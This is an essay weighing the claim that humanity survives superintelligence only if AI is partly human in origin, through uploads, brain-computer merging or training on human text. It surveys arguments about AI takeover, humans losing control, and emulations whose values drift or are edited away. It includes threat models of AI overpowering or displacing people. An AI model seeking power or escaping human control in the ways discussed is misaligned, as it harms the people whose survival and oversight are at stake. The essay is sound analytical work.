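# Does humanity's survival depend on AI being partly human in origin?

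## What the claim says and where it comes from

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Many researchers treat its arrival as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. One response is that humanity will survive superintelligence only if it is partly human in origin: a copy of a human mind, a union of a person and a machine, or a system that learned from what people have written.

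Much of the work on this risk goes into alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit what people want or value. Alignment researchers usually take the kind of AI as given and try to shape what it does. Advocates of partly human AI start with what the AI is made from. They hope that a mind with human origins would already have human values, so nobody would have to write those values down from scratch.

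The term "partly human AI" covers AI copied from human minds, joined to them, or trained on what they produce. These approaches are very different, and a finding about one rarely settles anything about the others.

### Three claims that often run together

The *necessity claim* is that humanity will not survive superintelligence unless the superintelligence is partly human in origin. A single credible way for AI without human origins to turn out well would refute it, so its defenders have to argue that such AI would be fatal almost regardless of what its makers do. They usually say that nothing in such an AI would give it a reason to care about people.

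The weaker *benefit claim* is that human origin makes survival more likely. Someone can hold it and still think that ordinary alignment work has decent odds of success. But for the claim to be true, a copied or merged mind has to be safer than the other AI that people could have built with the same time and money. Human origin doesn't guarantee that, since some humans have abused power.

A further claim is that people can build partly human AI before somebody builds superintelligence by another method. This claim is about engineering and timing, not about whether human origin is needed or useful. It matters most to those who accept the necessity claim, because if partly human AI is necessary and will come too late, the only hope is to delay superintelligence or never build it. If human origin is helpful but not necessary, building partly human AI too late only reduces the margin of safety.

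### The routes

There are five routes to partly human AI in the literature. They appear here roughly in order of how much of the finished system is a human mind, from most to least.

A *whole brain emulation* is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. To make one, researchers would need a *connectome*, a map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them. They would also need to know how each kind of cell responds to the signals it receives, and the *update rules* by which neurons and their connections change as the brain learns. Without the update rules, the program might at best give a person who never learns anything again. Given all of this and a fast enough computer, the program should have the memories, habits and loyalties of the person whose brain it came from. A person who exists in this form is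 an *upload*. An upload's entire mind is human in origin, and only the hardware and what it makes possible, such as running faster or making copies, are not.

A *partial brain emulation* models only some part or mechanism of the brain rather than a whole person. It reproduces part of how a human brain works, but it could not preserve any particular individual's character.

*Merging* means joining a living person and an AI so closely that they think or act as one system. The human part would be the person's own brain, still alive and in place, and everything on the other side of the connection would be ordinary AI. A *brain-computer interface* is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Many of these interfaces involve no merging. For example, a paralysed patient who moves a cursor with an implant is using the implant as a tool.

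The least clear part of the claim is how humans and AI would merge. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, told the writer Tim Urban in 2017 that an AI could become a "tertiary layer" of the mind, alongside the limbic system, which handles drives such as hunger, and the cortex, which does most deliberate thinking. The layer would feel like part of the self. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the forum writer niplav quotes Urban's account and finds the comparison imperfect, because the limbic system is not a planner that is smarter than the cortex and has different goals.

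niplav also tries to work out what merging could mean in practice. The AI might put possible outcomes before a person, take from the brain a signal of how desirable each one seems, and search for ways to reach the best-rated. A person might instead do the part of the thinking that engineers trust least in a machine, such as long-term planning, or might simply override the AI's choices. niplav could find no clear published account of how any of this would make AI go well, and thinks that most proposals come down to faster interaction between a human and a computer.

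*Neuromorphic AI* borrows the brain's methods without copying any particular brain, so it has nobody's memories or attachments. The design principles it borrows aren't distinctively human, since a mouse's neurons work in much the same way. On a strict reading it isn't partly human AI, because engineers don't copy it from a person or join it to one, and they don't have to train it on human work. It is relevant here mainly because research on brain emulation may produce it along the way. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Randal Koene, the founder of the brain-emulation charity Carboncopies, raised the worry that studying brains might yield the insights that let someone build superintelligent AI with no person in it.

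The last route is AI trained on human writing. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, and its makers then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers. Its human part is a record of what people have said and approved of, without the brain that produced the record. niplav describes a spectrum that runs from biological humans through people with implants, then emulations, to "human imitations", AI systems that imitate how people behave. niplav thinks an imitation deserves much less trust than an emulation in circumstances unlike those the imitation learned from.

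Unlike copying or joining, training on human text has already happened, and on a very large scale. If such training is enough to make an AI partly human, then people have partly human AI in time, and the remaining question is whether this makes human survival more likely. If it is not enough, the necessity claim implies that survival depends on copying or joining, which are much harder. The best-known texts behind the claim are mostly about those two routes.

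### Where the idea comes from

The view that humanity can survive only if AI is partly human in origin has no founding text. A reader has to assemble it from several authors, most of whom held a weaker view.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the classic description of copying a mind into a machine in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon models a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain in software and lets the patient switch between the tissue and the model until they feel the same. The surgeon then cuts the tissue away and repeats the process with the next layer, until the skull is empty and the person is in the machine. Moravec proposed uploading as a way for people to keep up with intelligent machines, but he did not claim that humanity's future depended on it. The "mind children" of the title are the machines themselves, which he was content to regard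 as humanity's descendants. In later writing he doubted that uploads could keep up. He expected them to come after AI and to fall behind it unless they made themselves radically non-human.

Five years after *Mind Children*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that superhuman intelligence would arise between 2005 and 2030, and argued that people could neither prevent it nor confine it. He described four ways it could happen: computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the first would clearly produce something other than people.

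Vinge called the path through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification. He thought it was very likely much easier than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". His more modest suggestions were to let teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments, and to build decision-support programs that take guidance from the user as well as giving information. He also thought a direct link to the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and he suggested giving the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

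Vinge had hoped to show that this path was safer as well as easier, but he admitted that he could not. He was sure of little more than that his proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added one of the better objections to the benefit claim, which is that humans evolved to see competition as deadly, so a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with a "kernel based on fang and talon". His best outcome was still one in which humans "would become their own successors", and that hope is behind the benefit claim.

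The link between brain interfaces and a machine takeover became more explicit in 2001, when the physicist Stephen Hawking told the magazine *Focus* that computers might develop intelligence and take over. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, a mailing-list post from that year, quotes his remedy in English: "We urgently need to develop direct connections to the brain", so that computers add to human intelligence. The post complains that newspapers instead reported a call for people to alter their DNA to stay ahead of machines. The computer scientist Peter Turney had suggested linking AI directly to human brains about a decade earlier, but Hawking's remark is an early and prominent example of proposing such a link as the answer to a machine takeover. Calling the connection urgent is a weaker claim than saying that humanity's survival depends on it.

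The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied within days in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). He largely agreed with Hawking about how fast machine intelligence was growing, and attributed the growth partly to progress in reverse-engineering the brain, as well as to faster computers. If so, the machines that overtake people would be based in part on the study of human brains. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) outlines a sequence that starts with brain-computer interfaces, continues with microscopic robots inside the brain and ends in full uploading. Kurzweil favoured connecting brains to computers, but he expected the connection alone to keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

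*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned Moravec's surgery into a list of engineering requirements: how finely to scan a brain, how to build a working model from the images, and how much computing power each level of detail would take. It is a feasibility study and does not argue that humanity's survival depends on AI being partly human in origin. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered emulation and brain-computer interfaces alongside AI as possible routes to superintelligence, and asked whether the world would be safer if emulation came first. He expected little of implants. In response to others' use of that verdict, niplav fairly points out that Bostrom was judging whether implants could produce superintelligence, which does not settle whether they would help with alignment.

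Koene favours copying more strongly than Bostrom does, and has argued that uploading is more feasible and more reliable than designing a safe AI. But he treated the matter as open at the 2019 workshop, where, according to Wiley, his main question was whether emulation would reduce the danger by letting humanity keep pace with AI, or increase it, for instance by giving enormous power to one uploaded bad actor.

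Two men who run technology companies brought the idea to a wide public. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called a merge of humans and AI "probably our best-case scenario" in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so humans and AI should be one team. He used "merge" loosely. Electrodes in the brain would count, and so might everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought phones and social media feeds had already begun the process.

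Calling an outcome the best case is a claim about its benefits, but Altman later offers a starker choice. Humans can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.) If those were the only possibilities, something close to the necessity claim would follow. Altman presents them as his guess and doesn't argue that there are no others.

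Musk has come closest to stating the necessity claim outright. Fortune (2017) reported his tweet that the aspiration for Neuralink was "to avoid AI becoming other". In 2018, according to Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he said that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) reports that he described the company's ultimate goal as a "long-term symbiosis with artificial intelligence", with medical uses as a stepping stone, and brain-computer interfaces as the best defence against being left behind. Business Insider's *If you can't beat 'em, join 'em* reported that he tweeted that proverb as Neuralink's mission statement in July 2020. Musk moves freely between saying that people must merge with machines and saying that brain-computer interfaces are the best defence, which are different claims.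 He also had a company to promote, and these statements describe its purpose without giving the argument behind it.

Others have since taken up Altman's term. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a newsletter essay, says it is hard to imagine humans keeping their "collective grasp on the world" without technological breakthroughs other than general AI, and lists a faster fusion of man and machine among them. This comes close to claiming that such breakthroughs are necessary for humans to keep control, but not that they are necessary for survival, since people could lose control and still survive.

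The view that humanity's survival depends on partly human AI also faces what may be called the *small-chance objection*, that such AI is so unlikely to arrive in time, or to work, that relying on it leaves little hope. One version appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, which argues that humans and AIs will not merge "by default", since people have never merged with their tools in millennia of invention. In Wiley's summary, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has helped to set up several AI safety organisations, doubted that emulation was a practical way of keeping up with AI and compared it to helping horses stay competitive with cars.

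## Why AI without human origins is said to be fatal

The small-chance objection is discouraging only if people have no other way to survive superintelligence. Defenders of the necessity claim think there is no other way, for three different reasons: only human minds reliably have human values, people who stay as they are will lose out to faster minds, and nobody alive is clever enough to make AI safe. Defenders rarely set out their reasoning in steps, and doing so shows how much they assume in each argument.

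### The argument from values

1. A superintelligence will rearrange the world to suit its goals, far more thoroughly than people can.
2. The range of possible goals is vast, and almost any goal pursued on that scale leaves no room for people.
3. Only a mind of human origin reliably contains human values.
4. So a superintelligence without human origins will almost certainly kill everyone.

Most of this argument comes from Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can.) She said that smarter agents can change the world more deeply, citing the difference between our ancestors' chipped stone tools and our laptops, and that most changes on the scale open to a superintelligence would kill us. Values already differ starkly across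 the animal kingdom, and the range of possible values seems much larger, so she compared designing a powerful AI that would leave human arrangements in place to threading a needle. Emulations appealed to her because they copy specific people, which makes them a "relatively known quantity".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that giving an AI almost all human values might not be enough. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he imagines minds that lack just one. A mind without boredom finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another mind enjoys the feeling of making a discovery or finding love, but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or loves anyone. Yudkowsky thinks either omission would leave the future with almost nothing of worth. He doesn't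 expect a superintelligence to notice and fix the error, because it would lack the standard it needed to recognize it.

The argument depends on the premise that only a mind of human origin reliably contains human values. The space of possible goals is so large that a goal picked at random would be fatal, but engineers don't pick goals at random. Salamon called the design problem "quite difficult", which is well short of impossible. Yudkowsky requires a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", metamorals being roughly the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. That requirement restricts what the AI values but leaves open what it is made from. He does say that the standard for telling moral improvement from decay exists physically only in human brains. If so, an AI's makers have to look for human values in brains, but it doesn't follow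 that only a copied brain can hold them.

One reply is that people might teach human values to a system that isn't human. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a way to do this in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and treats what people do as evidence about them. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. If a design like this worked for a superintelligence, the argument from values would fail.

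Nobody has shown that AI without human origins would be fatal. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview recorded in September 2025, said that "nobody knows how to specify what values those minds will have". That is a good reason to worry and a fair reason to look for alternatives. But the claim that humanity's survival depends on AI being partly human in origin requires a reason to think that no method of specifying those values exists, not just that none is known. The vast range of possible goals doesn't show that a method is impossible.

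The fragility of value is also a problem for people who would rather rely on uploads. If a single missing value can ruin the future, an upload whose values drift a little is dangerous too. Even a perfect copy might be dangerous to everyone whose values differ from those of the person copied. Salamon said that emulations care about how your atoms are arranged, then added "maybe" and showed a picture of marching soldiers. It is also unclear whether copies would keep human values at all.

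Value may also be less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks. A planet of contented chimpanzees seems better than a planet of paperclips, though chimpanzees lack much of what people care about. If the future loses value gradually as it departs from human values, an AI could have somewhat different values and still produce a future with some worth. That is only mildly reassuring about human survival, since an AI with a worthwhile life of its own might still want the planet. But survival is in one way easier to secure than a valuable future, because people could live alongside an AI with few human values as long as one of them was a firm reluctance to harm people.

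Salamon didn't think that humanity's survival depended on AI being partly human in origin, only that its chances were "probably better" with emulation. She thought a world with emulations would not last, because emulated researchers could design AI faster than biological ones, and AI without human origins would arrive anyway unless research somehow stopped. She wanted to emulate people first so that they would be better placed to design that AI safely. Her plan therefore assumes that AI without human origins can turn out well.

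### The argument from competition

1. Someone will eventually build superintelligence, because no ban or delay will last.
2. People who stay as they are will lose their influence to minds so much faster than their own.
3. People without influence will not survive.
4. People who merge with machines, or who become uploads, can keep up.
5. So humanity survives only by joining the superintelligence or becoming it.

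This is the reasoning behind Musk's remarks about merging and Altman's remark about two species that both want to be dominant. Others have stated Altman's view more strongly than he did. The Nation (2026) summarises his 2017 essay as saying that merging is our best chance of *surviving* superintelligence, but Altman had called it a best-case scenario. By June 2025, TechRadar reports, he was writing that "the merge happens slowly", which sounds more like a description of a trend than a plan for survival.

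In 2012, Koene based the argument on natural selection. He argued that selection operates everywhere and at every scale, so a species surpassed by something more capable is in danger whatever anyone intends. He thought the global cooperation needed to build a "friendly" AI was unrealistic, and that the idea of such an AI was confused, because a general intelligence has to be able to learn and change and so can't have a permanently fixed goal. In his view, people already live in a balance of power among intelligent members of one species, and uploading would let them take part in the next one. But uploads also learn and change, so if flexibility makes an AI's kindness unreliable, it makes an upload's kindness unreliable too.

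Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed the argument most fully in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He wrote that without a world government able to find and stop every small group with a few powerful chips, someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than we do, and people using tools with their hands won't be able to compete with it.

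He thought that having many companies build many AIs, so that none could dominate, would create an unstable balance. On Ethereum, one program's share of the network had fallen from over 70% to under 45% only because people worked to reduce it, and an AI that improves itself could pull ahead before anyone reacted. He also thought that even if the balance held, the AIs would keep people as pets.

Buterin's proposed solution starts with brain-computer interfaces, which he thought could cut communication delays between people and machines from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain would come next, and perhaps mind uploading after that. He also argued that involving a person in every step of a decision would be safer, because it would reduce the temptation to hand high-level planning to the AI, and so the chance that the AI does something nobody wanted.

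His later writing keeps to the same broad plan. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) describes a path, which he says isn't original to him, from AI as a tool, through closer feedback between people and machines, to a superintelligence that closely integrates the two. A post quoted by BlockTempo calls good AI "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots that carry a pilot inside. *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) prefers the image of a bicycle for the mind, which implies a much looser connection than merging because a rider can get off.

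*A Path to Human Autonomy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, states the conclusion most bluntly: "The only way to handle powerfully self-improving intelligence is to be that intelligence." It rejects merging as a compromise and calls for "digital people" with human values intact. Digital people could copy themselves, run fast, restore themselves from backups and keep improving, so a rogue AI would have to catch up with them instead of overtaking biological humans who stay the same. This is a long-term claim, and for the near term the essay recommends keeping AI as an obedient tool. It also treats uploading as only one way to make digital people. Someone might build a conscious being that shares human values without copying anybody, so even this essay doesn't quite say that the superintelligence must be human in origin.

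These arguments concern survival only if people without influence die, a premise that hardly anyone defends. *A Path to Human Autonomy* lists the alternatives to keeping up as enforced technological stagnation and becoming "powerless wards of a mighty AI", but wards, like pets, are alive. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at about 8% or 9%. Someone who believed that humanity was doomed unless it merged with AI could hardly give that figure without being nearly certain that it would merge in time.

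Buterin's real concern is people's control over their own lives. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, said he had enjoyed being a child in a safe world that others ran, and asked why living like that again under AI would be so bad. Buterin answered that many people would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep, and pointed to people worth tens of millions who don't retire. Wiblin suspected that such people are overrepresented in the news, and that many others are happy with a quiet family life. Someone could agree with Buterin about all of this and still expect humanity to survive under AI.

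A defender could say that an AI which cares nothing for people has no reason to keep them as pets. That may well be right, but it relies on the argument from values for the missing step, along with the doubtful premise that only minds of human origin can be trusted to care. People can survive without influence if a non-human AI can care about them. Otherwise, its values are the reason they die, and competition only gives it the opportunity.

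The premise that no ban or delay will last has more support, though some of it is weak. In his slides *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Trent McConaghy considers the alternatives one at a time and dismisses nearly all of them before arriving at a "competitive substrate", meaning brains that technology has made powerful enough to compete. His argument depends on each dismissal being sound, but his whole case against slowing AI down is the phrase "no actual brakes".

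Hyperdimensional argues that strict limits on AI would take unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and predicts that people will "roll the dice" for now. *A Path to Human Autonomy* points out that a ban on all AI research would have to cover unmonitored personal computers everywhere. It suggests that nationalising the leading AI companies might gain a couple of years, perhaps three.

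These are reasons to expect that a delay would have serious drawbacks and wouldn't last, but they don't show that it is impossible. Buterin agrees that slowing technology down can't work forever, but he cites nuclear non-proliferation as a case where it has worked so far. His 2025 essay also proposes what Coinlive describes as a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware. The public may be more willing to accept a delay than the pessimists assume. In each of nine small Twitter polls that Buterin ran, most respondents said they would rather delay advanced AI by a decade for everyone than let one group monopolise it with a decade's head start.

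Superintelligence might also be harder to build than either side expects, or people might decide not to build it. Russell remarks in *Human Compatible* that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they have perhaps made a mistake somewhere. This is more of a jibe than an argument, but it is true that the surgery looks compulsory only to someone who has already accepted that the technology is coming. The necessity claim could still be true in a world that never built superintelligence, since it concerns what would happen if somebody did, but nobody there would need to act on it.

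Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disputes the premise that merged people could keep up with AI. He says people don't merge with their tools because it is a terrible idea, not because they lack the technology. Surgeons could already implant swords or guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. He thinks a calculator in the head is not much better than one in the hand, and that a real merger would mean rewiring every part of the brain until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still yours.

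Alexander also thinks that merging with AI would come too late to help. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone. Then the programs improved until the human added nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for AI in general to end before mergers are possible. He thinks the eccentric rich people who eventually try merging will still be far behind AI, only slightly less so than other humans.

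McConaghy takes the opposite view of tools, saying that we are "natural-born cyborgs" and that a bicycle or a keyboard becomes part of whoever uses it. If that is merging, then people do merge with their tools, but merging with a bicycle doesn't help anyone keep up with a faster mind. Alexander claims only that merging won't happen *by default*, while Buterin is proposing a deliberate effort. Alexander's objection also leaves open whether merging is necessary.

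Experiments can show how well implants and human-AI teams work, but no implant can remove the limits of the biological brain. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely" to match the speed and capacity of non-biological systems. McConaghy's slides also end with a mind that has moved from a mixture of biology and silicon to silicon alone. The argument from competition therefore supports uploading, with merging as at most a stage on the way.

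Competition would also continue after everyone had uploaded. Salamon warned that uploads who compete with one another could lose their values, because they could engineer the skills a job needs without the rest of what makes up a person. *A Path to Human Autonomy* raises the same concern, that digital people under enough pressure would "optimize away their humanity" and become what they were defending against. Preventing this would require rules about how uploads may change themselves and an authority able to enforce them on minds that are easy to copy and hide. An authority with that much reach could probably also stop people from building superintelligence, which, according to the argument, nobody can do.

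### The argument from competence

1. A superintelligence will kill everyone unless somebody works out beforehand how to align it.
2. The solution has to work the first time, because a failure leaves nobody to try again.
3. People as they are can't find such a solution.
4. Enhanced people could.
5. So humanity survives superintelligence only if enhanced people solve alignment first.

The main source for this argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Soares gives several reasons in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*. He says developers grow modern AI systems instead of crafting them, so they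 can't predict what the systems will do. He thinks alignment is close to impossible at present, based on a comparison with computer security, where defenders have to anticipate every attack. He also argues that nobody gets a second attempt.

Soares and Yudkowsky want an international ban on work towards superintelligence, and they hope the delay will allow time for biotechnology to produce people clever enough to take on the problem. The ban has to come first because enhancing people would be slow, while MIRI's *The Problem* says that AI able to do anything a person can do already seems within reach.

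The argument depends on the premise that people as they are can't solve alignment. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, begins with a post that Yudkowsky published on April Fool's Day 2022, which says that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Half of that complaint is about a lack of effort, which cleverer researchers wouldn't fix but money, laws or a serious scare might.

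Alignment may be "close to impossible at present", but the field is young, and young fields often look hopeless. A ban that lasted long enough for enhanced children to grow up would give ordinary researchers the same decades to work. They might still fail, but people who expect them to are judging by a period when few researchers worked on the problem and had little time. Enhancement also carries a risk, because people clever enough to align a superintelligence could also build an unaligned one sooner.

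Even if the argument from competence is sound, it requires human origin only in the people who solve the problem, not in the AI. The enhanced researchers could align a system that was neither copied from a brain nor joined to one, and humanity would survive it. That outcome would make the necessity claim false, even though the argument seems to support it.

The two are less distinct if the researchers are themselves uploads. Salamon imagined a country four years ahead of its rivals, as she said the United States was with the atomic bomb. If that country emulated its researchers and ran them a hundred or a thousand times faster than biological people, they would have four hundred or four thousand years of working time to design safety measures. Such a team might well count as a human superintelligence. But its job would still be to make another AI safe, and it would have no reason to start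 unless it thought that was possible.

### What counts as human origin

None of the three arguments establishes the necessity claim, partly because "human origin" can mean very different things. On the loosest meaning, learning from human writing is enough. AI developers already meet that condition without trying, so the claim gives them little practical guidance. It would still be a warning against reaching superintelligence the way AlphaZero learned chess in 2017, by playing against itself without studying human games. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a descendant of models trained on human text to kill everyone, so on their view meeting the condition would not prevent extinction.

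Under the strictest meaning, only uploads count. The claim is then substantial, and its defenders have to show that every other method fails: teaching an AI human values, having it learn them from what people do, or letting enhanced or merely patient researchers solve alignment. The three arguments give reasons to think some of these methods are hard, but they don't prove that any of them is impossible.

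Merging is an unstable middle position because it can mean very different things. If it includes being close friends with a chatbot, as Altman allowed, then it has already happened and the claim is nearly trivial again. The claim needs almost as much proof as it does for uploads if merging means Alexander's rewired brain.

A defender might instead define human origin by its result, counting an AI as partly human only if it has acquired or kept human values. That would exclude a chatbot that had only been trained on a lot of human text, and an upload that had lost its human values through competition. But it would include an AI that people had built from scratch and successfully taught human values. The claim would then be that humanity can survive a superintelligence only if the superintelligence has human values, which alignment researchers can accept regardless of where the AI came from.

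## Whether a mind copied from a human would keep human values

*Whole brain emulation*, a short profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises the case for trusting uploads from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An emulation of an entire brain would probably have motives similar to the original's. People also have a great deal of experience understanding one another, so they might be better at spotting when an emulation was about to do something its makers didn't intend.

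The point about motives is nearly true by definition. To behave as a particular person would, a program has to reproduce whatever makes that person want things, even if the engineers don't know where in the brain it is. If a woman loved her children before the scan, a good copy of her will love them afterwards. The point about understanding is less certain, because people learn to read each other by living among others who have faces, bodies and similar lifespans, and an upload might have none of these. 80,000 Hours also cautions that human motives might not last in such an alien environment, and that it might not be entirely good if they did, since humans can be selfish and cruel.

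### Copies that are slightly wrong

The brain's moment-to-moment activity seems fairly robust, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still talk and think. Learning, which depends on the rules by which the brain changes with experience, is more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, tranquillisers such as Valium make it harder to form memories, and lack of sleep makes it harder to retain what was learned during the day. Much of this happens through chemistry that simple neuron models leave out.

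An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore start out like the original person and gradually become someone else. Over weeks, it would learn from each experience a little differently from the original, perhaps holding on to resentments for too long or failing to grow attached to anyone new. The effect might resemble long-term drug use, which can change someone's moods and judgement while leaving them recognisable. A larger error might put the emulation into a state that no living brain could enter, and experience with people would then be a poor guide to its behaviour.

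The comparison with drugs is also mildly reassuring, since many people take antidepressants for years and remain decent. Value drift on that scale would hardly matter in an ordinary citizen, but it matters more in a mind that runs fast and exists in many copies. It would also be hard to detect. Scanning would probably destroy the original brain, so testers would have nobody to compare the copy with, and they couldn't easily tell whether a change came from a faulty update rule or from the ordinary growth a person goes through in a year.

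Engineers could prevent this kind of drift by leaving out the update rules, but an emulation that can't learn would be useless for most work that takes longer than a few minutes.

Where researchers couldn't measure how some part of the brain works, they might instead use machine learning to train a substitute until the whole program behaved correctly. But many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in a test, so training might find one that differs from the one in a human brain. The emulation might match its original for half a minute and then diverge as the trained parts did more and more of the learning. Each substitute part therefore weakens the reason for trusting an upload, which is that it is a human mind.

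Some simplification is surely harmless, because a person's character can't depend on the exact position of every molecule. But engineers would need to know which details they could safely leave out, and that would require much of the understanding that copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Editing

A perfect copy of a human mind isn't a superintelligence. Running it faster gives it more time to think, but it still thinks like the original. An upload who wants to match the best AI will probably have to change how their mind works.

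Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part disturbs the others, and warned that once people start editing brains, the results can become "inhuman fast". Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they were. Improving memory, for example, might also make it harder to forgive. A person who wanted to concentrate better could end up like the mind Yudkowsky imagined, which feels no boredom and repeats one experience forever.

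Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how people might improve emulations by trial and error. They could alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes, test the alterations on many copies, delete the failures and build on whatever worked. He expects most of the altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill. This search would weed out changes that made an emulation confused or slow, but it would keep a change that made one cleverer and slightly less caring, unless someone tested for that loss.

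Uploads who edit themselves must also judge the result with the mind they have just edited. For example, someone who has reduced her capacity for guilt is unlikely to feel guilty about having done so. She could keep an unedited copy of herself and give it a veto, an advantage over biological people, who can't consult their past selves. But this works only if the edited version still respects the veto and the unedited copy can understand what the edited version is doing. Once the edited version is much more intelligent, the copy faces the usual alignment problem of supervising a mind smarter than its own.

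Editing a copied mind could remove the limits on what a human brain can become. People's values change all the time through parenthood, religion or war, and most of these changes aren't disasters, but they happen within those limits.

### Power

People behave well partly because of their values and partly because they depend on others, such as employers, neighbours and doctors, and can be sent to prison. Copying a brain preserves the values but removes most of these restraints. An upload that suddenly gained power might come to want different things, or it might finally do what the original had always wanted to do. In either case, the original's good behaviour would be weak evidence of how the upload would behave.

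Besides the danger of drift, an upload with bad values might keep them. 80,000 Hours points out that digital people wouldn't age or die, so they could lock in values for a very long time, in the worst case as a stable totalitarian state. Even the most secure human dictator eventually dies, but an uploaded dictator could rule for much longer, especially if the copy faithfully preserved the original's values.

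### Selection among copies

Even if every copy were exact and every upload began as a good person, competition could change which kinds of mind were common. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this might happen. In the first, uploads save effort by handing mental tasks to specialised modules, starting with arithmetic, then language, and eventually decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals slowly displace uploads who insist on doing their own thinking. The economy might end up with no whole minds in it, and perhaps nothing conscious. In the second, the workers are still conscious, but humour, love, games and art disappear because they give no competitive advantage.

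Bostrom wants to undermine the assumption that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, not to predict either outcome. Error-checking can remove mistakes in copying, but he argues that even exact copying wouldn't prevent such outcomes, because uploads would still learn, enhance themselves and combine modules in unpredictable ways. Competition wouldn't need new kinds of mind to select from, because some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and their copies would multiply.

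His remedy is what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could tax outsourcing, for example, and subsidise minds that still enjoy their lives. A country that tried this alone would fall behind countries that didn't.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects a milder outcome, in which emulations ("ems") are recognisably human but reject many values that people now hold dear. He assumes that brains will still be too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them beyond a limited set of tweaks, so employers have to choose among whole people. Most wages go to copies of about a thousand originals. These ems tend to be clever, conscientious, agreeable and religious, and they work perhaps twelve hours a day. Most ems are temporary copies that end after a short task.

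In this world, ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins, but their survival is not very secure. Hanson suggests that the era might last only a year or two in calendar time, and notes that instability in em society limits how long humans can expect to live. Humans' safety would depend more on ems continuing to respect their property than on ems caring about them.

Bostrom and Hanson disagree mainly about whether anyone could take minds apart and recombine the pieces. Emulations would make it easier to learn how, because researchers could experiment on copies and undo their mistakes, so I expect the limit Hanson sees to weaken with time. Even if he is right, competition would favour a narrow and unusual sample of human values.

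Whoever owned the hardware could also deliberately select which copies to run. Shulman describes how they might save a copy whose loyalties they liked, test it in staged situations and inspect its software. They could then run it briefly, delete it before its values could change, and start again from the saved version. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. Copies of one saved mind could staff an entire army or police force, with an officer for every resident, and that force could uphold either a liberal constitution or an appalling and permanent dictatorship.

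Resetting the copies would largely solve the problem of drift, but it would give control to whoever held the saved file. Kind copies might still help do something terrible, because each would see only an hour's work and remember nothing of the hours before.

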